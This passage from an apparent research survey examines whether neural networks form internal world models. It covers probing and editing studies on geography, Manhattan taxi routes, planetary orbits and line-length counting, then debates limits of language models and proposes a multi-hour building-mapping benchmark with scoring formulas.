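A probe could produce a reasonable world map that the model doesn't have. If the model represented only which country each city is in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every city at its country's centre. In their best control for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. Their error measure, where 0.5 is random, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. When they left out a borough of New York, the error was 0.43, close to random. They call the result weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

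The evidence from editing the network is stronger for time than for space. Fixing the value of one artificial neuron changed the decade in which the model placed a song, film or book. For space, switching neurons off made some predictions worse, such as the word "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna. These neurons evidently matter for geographical text, but that doesn't show that the model calculates with coordinates.

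This map also came from the training text, so it is no evidence that the model can learn the layout of a new building.

### Four junctions in a row

A map needs correct connections as well as readable positions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of the world, ideally a homomorphism, which preserves how moves lead from one state to another. The example of a tiny city shows how a model can get these connections wrong even when every turn it predicts is legal.

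Junctions A, B, C and D lie along one street, from west to east. A car starts at A and goes east or west at each junction, except that it can only go east from A and only west from D.

A model predicts "east" at the start and then always reverses the last move. Every prediction is legal, because the car can always go back the way it came, so the model scores 100% on a test of whether each next turn is legal. But its predictions imply a city with only two junctions, joined by one street.

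| Moves so far | True position | Legal next turns | Model's next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | B | east, west | west |
| East, east, west | B | east, west | east |
| East, east | C | east, west | west |

The first two histories both lead to B, so the model should allow the same continuations after each, but it allows different ones. "East" leads to B and "east, east" leads to C. The same next turns are legal at both junctions, so telling them apart requires looking two turns ahead. Going east twice is possible from B but runs off the street from C, yet the model continues identically from both.

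Suppose the network also keeps a count of east moves minus west moves, but no later layer uses it. A linear probe would identify the junction correctly every time, even though editing the count would not change any prediction.

### The Manhattan taxi study

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this reasoning into a general test, based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Two histories should allow the same continuations if they lead to the same state, and should differ in at least one continuation if they don't, though that continuation may be many moves long.

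They trained transformers on routes between 4,580 Manhattan intersections, writing each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks. To test whether the models could reroute, they replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Varied traffic | Random walks |
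|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn legal | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Probe names the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same place, same continuations | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Continuations that tell places apart | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

All three models look excellent on the standard checks in the top two rows. They differ widely in the later rows, and the differences don't all favor the same model.

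The same-place test is strict. It counts a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%, and a pair of histories fails on a single mismatch. Efficient routes also rarely include a recovery from a wrong turn, so when a model trained on them gives a legal detour a low probability, that may reflect how taxis usually drive rather than an error in the model's map of the streets.

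That explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random walks, which still failed the same-place test half the time. Vafa and colleagues used this model's routes to make the published map with impossible streets. They fixed the true intersections and had an algorithm add a false street only when the routes required it. For comparison, they made a map from correct routes corrupted at the model's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random mistakes. Yet the model still found its way when forced to detour on half of its turns. An incoherent map, by this measure, didn't make it fragile in the way people who cite the study often suppose.

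The breadth of the training data mattered in Othello too. A network trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored about equally on the older checks. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the same-state test only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is from 2023, so the puzzles are worth rerunning on current models.

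In a later experiment, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) edited a taxi model's internal representation of its position. The experiment used pairs of intersections that were both one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. After the taxi arrived at one, the researchers subtracted the vector for that intersection and added the vector for the other. In up to 82.5% of 200 scenes, the model then made the right move for the new intersection. Edits using directions from a trained probe worked in at most 59%. These results show that the model uses its position, but it could still have some of the streets wrong. Earlier work summarised in the maze study by Li and colleagues found that small transformers trained on mazes can also represent which cells connect.

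### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts motion learns the force behind it. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then briefly trained it to predict the force from some examples and checked its predictions for the rest. A network that represents masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to predict the others correctly.

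It did not. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and had software search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is F = G·m₁m₂/r². The software found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance r. When a model received the true state as input, the same procedure recovered Newton's law. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to group different boards with the same legal next moves, the same confusion as between B and C in the toy city.

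Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original study turned positions into tokens. That study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the network any information about which bins were close together in space. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, too rough for calculating distances.

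They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks robust. A network with a context of 100 positions represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse (R² of about 0.998) better than the force (0.9). A network with a context of only two positions represented the force (0.999) better than the ellipse. The network with the longer context also predicted more accurately.

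A network in which researchers found no Newtonian force may therefore still have a model of orbits, based on Kepler's geometry rather than Newton's mechanics. On Andreas's scale, that would make it an orrery rather than a simulator. The evidence of Newton's mechanics in the short-context network needs one more check. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input, so a probe on an untrained network would show how much the training added.

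### A position on a curve

Spatial quantities in a building are continuous, and critics sometimes doubt that a network built on tokens can handle them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied a modest case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue text with a fixed line width, the model must judge whether the next word fits on the line. It receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains.

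The model stores the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, with nearby counts next to each other. A linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. A curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable with activations of about the same size, whereas a straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between counts.

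The curve also makes it easy to compare the current character count with the line width. An attention head responds strongly when two vectors point the same way, and certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. If the line is 50 characters wide and the text has reached about 45, the two vectors line up and the head responds strongly, which indicates that the edge is near.

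The researchers tested this by editing the model's activity. Removing the six-dimensional part mainly damaged the prediction of line breaks, and replacing it with the average activity for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, into ordinary prose. This interfered with the counting heads and disrupted the line break.

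Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried to find all this with probes and editing alone, and failed. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They succeeded after an unsupervised method showed them which features were active.

A line of text has one dimension and at most 150 positions here, so it is much simpler than a floor plan. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found clean curves when the model could get the quantity from the token itself, but more complicated or incoherent patterns when it had to combine information from many places in the text, as it must to track an agent's position. Greater size may not solve this on its own, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size does not determine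 how well it breaks lines.

### Where multimodal models keep locations

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a simple location code in 11 multimodal models. They put objects at each of 16 places in a picture, recorded the models' activity at the word naming the object, and averaged out everything specific to the object. This left a vector for each place, and the vectors formed a rough grid.

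Kang and colleagues then edited these vectors while the models answered questions about real photographs. Swapping left for right reversed the models' preferred answer in about 64% of cases (the median across models), compared with 29.5% for random vectors of equal size. The activity at an object's word starts to encode the object's location in the early layers, but editing that location has the most effect in the middle layers. The vectors encode positions on a flat grid over the picture, which the researchers link to the models' trouble with depth. A model would still have to convert this egocentric description of one view into a map of the room.

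*Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) also looked for depth. Pushing the model's activity along a probe's main direction shifted its internal 3D reading as predicted 90% of the time, while pushing along a vector the probe could not read did so only at chance level. This is weaker evidence than a changed answer would be, because the measured outcome is internal to the model.

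*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) could only partly read spatial quantities in text-only models, with R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40, though editing the middle layers did steer the output. The readings got much worse in the final layers, and the paper concludes that the representation is not persistent. Persistence here means from layer to layer within one pass, and the last layers have to prepare the next word anyway. The paper also found that different tasks don't share one representation, which is a bigger problem for the idea of a single internal map.

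### Agents and their histories

Much less work exists on agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly, and 75.7% in its best setting, where a linear probe identified 39.1%. The probes usually found the agent and the goal but also marked several neighbouring cells, and they recovered the walls poorly. Accuracy fell considerably after the model had reasoned about its move. The model's internal activity seems to hold a rough map that favours what matters for the next step.

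Nobody seems to have probed a frontier model for the layout of a place it explored hours earlier. In most harnesses, once a picture has left the context window and the harness processes the remaining text afresh, a probe can find only what that text contains or implies. In the exploration tests by Liu and colleagues, which asked the models for positions rather than probing for them, the typical error rose from about half a metre to between 1.4 and 2.1 m for objects whose pictures had left the window. The record of the agent's movements was still there, so probes could help show whether the models failed to work out positions from that record or worked them out but didn't use them.

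### What a map found, or not found, proves

Othello-GPT disproves the strongest version of the sceptics' claim by showing that next-token prediction can produce an internal representation of a spatial state that the network can use. Researchers can also locate and change what a network stores about a disc on a board or an object in a photograph, which partly answers Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to where a language model keeps what it knows about an entity.

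A probe's result applies only to the layer, question and range of inputs that the researchers tested. It also doesn't establish that the model has a coherent map. Probes could read positions from the taxi models, for example, even though the streets those models had learned didn't fit together. Nor can a probe show that a map will last, unless the test removes the original observations and controls what the notes contain.

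Failing to find a map is only limited evidence that none exists. The Othello researchers used the wrong categories, the orbit researchers may have looked for the wrong law, and the Anthropic team started with the wrong quantities. A convincing negative result has to rule out such mistakes. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) comes closer than most. It tested for spatial relations in the vector that CLIP, a caption-matching model like OpenCLIP, uses to summarize a caption. On the paper's measure, a linear probe scored 0.07 in the last layer and a nonlinear one 0.09, while a probe that received only an unordered list of the caption's words scored 0.36. These scores, together with probes on the relation words themselves, suggest that the summary loses the relation, though larger models with a different design may keep it.

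Researchers should try both egocentric and allocentric coordinates before they report that an agent in a building lacks a map. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes in the grid worlds might shrink, as it did in Othello, if the probes were trained to predict what lies two cells ahead of the agent instead of what lies in row three.

Only the developers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can read the models' internal activity, so outsiders can't run any of these probes on them. Outsiders can still run the same-place test, which only requires an agent to reach one room by two different routes and then choose a route from there.

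## Results that would confirm or refute a ceiling

Yann LeCun made the best-known prediction about the limits of language models in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argued that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text spells this out. About a year later, GPT-4 could correctly answer what happens to the object.

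The example was well known by then, so GPT-4 may have trained on the answer. A narrower version of LeCun's claim has not been refuted, because a model that can state that the object moves may still be unable to predict from pictures where it will end up.

LeCun's April 2026 claim that almost none of today's agent systems can predict the outcome of their actions was soon outdated. By July, Rodionov had agents writing simulators of unfamiliar games and checking them against every recorded screen. Most commercial agents don't do this, so LeCun may have been right about the products, but the models were capable of more. ARC Prize expected AI to need far more moves than people to learn a game, which held true for about six months.

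The optimists have made fewer testable predictions. In April 2026 Brockman considered it settled that text models learn the rules behind their data and can apply them in new contexts. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit that view, while Fable 5's trouble in the fan-made Pokémon game fits it badly. But Brockman named no test or date, so neither result can prove him right or wrong. Anastasis Germanidis, a co-founder of the video company Runway, which sells a rival kind of world model, made an equally vague prediction against language models. He told The Deep View, in *How world models became AI's next frontier*, that they will soon stop improving because their developers are using up the available data.

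A useful prediction about a ceiling would name a test, a score and a date.

### Why a ceiling needs a rival that passes

If every language model failed to remember a building after four hours, the cause might be the way language models work. It might also be blurry pictures, a faulty answer key or too little training data, which would affect any system. Showing that the ceiling is specific to language models therefore requires a different kind of system that succeeds on the same test.

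Human performance can only show that the task is possible, and on MentalMap's viewpoint questions it didn't show that. A conventional robotics mapping program, which builds a 3D map from camera pictures while estimating its own position, can show that the pictures contain enough information. Neither comparison tests LeCun and Li's claim that training a network differently would help. Testing that requires a rival network, trained differently but with similar data and computing.

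LeCun's own explanation for the failures depends on data. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes by eye, roughly 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a language model. If the missing 98% explains the failures, a language model trained on the same video as its rival should do about as well. If the prediction target is the problem, it should still fail. So far the two sides have mostly trained on different data, so neither explanation has been ruled out.

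### Rivals that plan with a learned state

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test of LeCun's preferred design. It built on Meta's V-JEPA 2 and trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video. That is slightly longer than the 13,900 hours or so a child needs to take in 10¹⁵ bytes at the rate LeCun assumed for the eye, 20 megabytes per second. But the video carries far less detail than a child sees and shows a much narrower range of activities.

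A separate, frozen network turns each picture into a set of features, and RoboJEPA predicts how these features will change after a given robot movement. To plan, a program uses RoboJEPA to predict the results of many movement sequences, then picks the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of a picture of the desired result. RoboJEPA serves as P(s′ | s, a) here, except that it predicts a single outcome instead of a probability for each possible outcome.

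On a real robot arm, the larger models succeeded this often:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The last two are vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. They are the closest to language models in this comparison. They did better on the hardest task and much worse on the other two. Zholus and colleagues suspect that these models struggled with lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. The researchers also warn against a direct comparison, because the models had different training and a picture of the finished task gives different information than a sentence does.

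None of this tests a lasting map, because the tasks take place in front of the robot and, at each step, the model has direct access to at most eight earlier steps.

Zholus and colleagues fitted several curves to the errors of RoboJEPA models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked which curve best predicted the errors of the two larger models. On simulated kitchens, the best curve levels off at an error of about 0.17, and they conclude that RoboJEPA is close to saturation with its current data and training. The ordinary power law, which predicted the larger models less well, levels off at 0.075. LeCun's favoured approach therefore also appears to have a ceiling, but the estimate of where it lies depends on the choice of curve.

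Whether models improve with size also depends on how they are trained. In a task where the arm had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones when the models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. After Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps and added sharper pictures at the end of training, larger models did better fairly consistently, and the estimated floor fell. Earlier, they had found that the models scaled predictably with features from V-JEPA 2.1 but not with those from V-JEPA 2. Someone who had stopped at two-step training or at V-JEPA 2 features could have reported that this kind of world model doesn't improve with size.

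LeCun's 2022 example was about pushing objects. In simulation, no model could push an object towards its target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly 100 times as many as models needed to learn to move the arm to a given position.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a related design from LeCun's new company, stacks several predictors, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level sets a distant subgoal, and the lower levels work out how to reach it. With a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. When the three-level model planned only in short steps, success was about 22%, so the gain depended on planning with subgoals. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which is roughly what a map should do.

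The camera and background stayed the same throughout, so the robot did not have to learn a new place. The paper, which LeCun co-wrote, also argues for adding levels because errors compound when a model predicts many small steps in a row. LeCun makes the same objection to language models. It applies to his own designs as well, and researchers on both sides are looking for ways around the problem.

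### Rivals that generate the scene

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and opened it to eligible subscribers three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). It generates a scene with sound while the user moves through it. Reports differ on how long the scene holds together. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) gives up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction" and says that objects can change or drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around.

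*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers spotted in Google's launch footage. In one, a castle tower turns from square to round within about 11 seconds. These are casual observations of selected clips, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. For a proper test, Popular AI suggests putting an object behind a wall, walking away, coming back, and checking whether it is still the same object in the same place. Now that the public has access, outsiders could do this hundreds of times.

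World Labs' newer system, *Atlas* (2026), addresses the problem more directly. It attaches each picture it receives to a position in 3D space and uses all of them to generate new views. It produces up to a minute of video and can also output explicit 3D geometry. It generated flights over Stanford's main quadrangle from between two and 25 photographs taken on the ground. The company says that two or three pictures are often enough for a faithful reconstruction and that the model can use more than a hundred.

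GPT-5 could barely combine ground-level views into one layout on MindCube's Among questions, so Atlas may have an ability that language models lacked in 2025. But the examples come from the company, and Atlas doesn't have to decide where to look or notice that someone has moved the furniture. A hundred photographs are also far fewer than an agent collects in a few hours.

### Different tests, similar ingredients

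The main results for these systems come from robot arms, simulated mazes and generated video, while language models are tested on games or questions about photographs. RoboJEPA's trial against the two text-guided robot models is a partial exception. So is LeCun and Li's work on Cambrian-S, which did no better with its next-frame predictor on one-hour videos than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On this evidence, no rival has passed a test of lasting maps that language models fail.

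The designs also have a lot in common. RoboJEPA and the predictors in H-JEPA are transformers. Atlas is a transformer that generates its output in sequence, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more compute. Genie 4 builds on Google's Gemini models, and Gangwar reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene as it develops and breaks complicated requests into steps. If one of these systems passed, that would be evidence against the idea that transformers or scaling are the obstacle. The remaining possible obstacles would be what the network learns to predict, whether its training data includes actions, and whether it stores positions explicitly.

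Some researchers expect language models to be combined with separate world models. Kanazawa told Scientific American that a language model could serve as the "interface" while a world model supplies the memory of space and time. A decisive test must distinguish this combination from a language model that keeps its own map.

### A test that could decide

The design below is this reference's proposal, and so are its thresholds. It puts together controls that earlier studies used one at a time.

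A program generates 40 buildings with about 30 rooms each, and nobody sees them before the test. Some rooms look almost alike, so an agent can't rely on appearance alone. No room has a name. The agent receives only pictures, without coordinates or descriptions, and moves by walking and turning.

**The visit** lasts four hours at one picture per second, or 14,400 pictures. Hassabis's estimate puts this at around 12 million tokens, so pictures of the early rooms will have dropped out of a million-token context window long before the end. In half the buildings, the agent chooses its own route. In the rest, every system follows the same route. Comparing the two shows whether a system fails because it maps badly or because it explores badly.

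After two hours, the program moves a quarter of the objects. The agent later passes some of them in their new places and sees someone carry others out of a room in a closed box. The questions cover only changes that the agent could have seen or worked out.

Each test question gives the agent a photograph of a place or an object, and the agent has to go there. RoboJEPA already accepts goals in this form, and a multimodal language model can too, so both can take the same test without anyone having to translate a map into words. A system that only generates views would need a simple program that uses those views to steer. Some questions require the agent to take a direct route between two places it has visited only by separate paths.

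The score for each goal is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the agent walked, or zero if it never arrives. An agent that walks 50 m when 40 m would have been enough scores 0.8. Since a system could also succeed by searching the building from scratch, the average needs adjusting:

H = (s − c) / (p − c)

Here s is the model's average, p is the average for people, and c is the average for a search program that has never been in the building. If people average 0.80, the search program 0.20 and the model 0.59, then H = (0.59 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.65. The model is 65% of the way from knowing nothing about the building to knowing it as well as a person does.

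A second number separates memory from sight:

P = H for places last seen over two hours ago / H for places seen in the last ten minutes

A model that sees poorly but remembers well would have a low H and a P close to 1. Liu and colleagues' much shorter test gives an idea of the range. The ratio of accuracy on evidence that had left the context window to accuracy on evidence still in it was about 0.95 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.33 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

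At least 30 people do the same task as the models, with the same pictures and controls, and half of them have a notepad. The people with notepads are the fairer comparison because the models also keep written records.

**Memory and tools.** The basic setting gives the model only a file for its own notes. Three settings replace the notes with only recent pictures, with compaction, or with a searchable archive of every picture. Three others keep the notes and add either Python, vision tools that estimate distances, or a conventional mapping program. An eighth combines the archive with Python, as in Fox and colleagues' best setup. Testing all 16 combinations of memory and tools would cost twice as much and add little.

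At the rates of Hu's two Pokémon runs, a 14,400-turn run would cost about $530 to $820. Testing the basic setting in all 40 buildings and each of the other seven settings in ten buildings would take 110 runs, or roughly $58,000 to $90,000 per model. If scores typically vary by 15 points from one building to the next, the margin of error is about 5 points with 40 buildings and 9 with ten, so ten buildings are enough to detect an effect as large as the one memory settings had on ARC-AGI-3, but not a small one.

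Testers repeat these tests with at least three successive models from at least two developers, using new buildings each time. They also rerun the oldest model on each new set to check whether the buildings have become easier or harder. Before each round, sceptics and optimists publish the scores they expect. Zholus and colleagues' method of fitting a curve to smaller models' results and checking it against larger models would also work here.

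Developers should be allowed to train on similar buildings, because the dispute is partly about what training can achieve. But some test buildings should differ in style and size from anything the public version of the program generates. Otherwise a pass might only show that the model had learned patterns in the program's output. The proposed FireRed run with a shuffled map would be a cheap way to try the same idea before paying for the full test.

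### What each result would mean

A system passes if H and P are both at least 0.9, and it clearly fails if H stays below 0.5. The price limits of $800 and $8,000 are ten and a hundred times the human cost, assuming a person would do the four-hour visit for $80. All of these numbers are provisional, and testers should adjust them after a pilot but before the first real run.

| Meaning of "ceiling" | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it | Result that would leave it open |
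|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture cannot keep a lasting map | A proof that also covers models that write notes and read them back | One language model passes without a mapping program | Any number of failed runs |
| Training never finds a way | Language models of at least four sizes stay below 0.5 after every main kind of training, while a rival with the same data and computing passes | A trained language model passes in buildings twice as large as any in its training | Both kinds of system fail, or the rival had better data |
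| The price is too high | After three generations, a passing run still costs over $8,000 and the price is hardly falling | A passing run costs under $800 | The price lies in between, or nothing has passed yet |
| Today's systems fail | The best current models stay below 0.5 in all eight settings | One current model passes in a setting that any customer can use | Scores fall between 0.5 and 0.9, or testers tried only one setting |

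Theory has already settled most of the question about the architecture. A pass would also show that a trained model keeps a lasting map of the world, but we could not conclude anything from failures about weights that nobody has tried.

The claim about training is the one that LeCun and his critics disagree about, and it is the hardest to confirm. Researchers can only rule out the methods they have tried, so even the result in the table would be provisional confirmation. Confirming the claim would also require an expensive experiment that trains a language model and a JEPA on the same video of the same buildings. Otherwise, a rival's success could reflect better data, as Molmo's lead over OpenCLIP may have.

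If a language model passed only with the mapping program, that would refute the claim that language models will fail however well they are equipped, but support Kanazawa's expectation that they need a separate memory for space. Swapping in a much weaker language model would then show how much the program contributed to the success.
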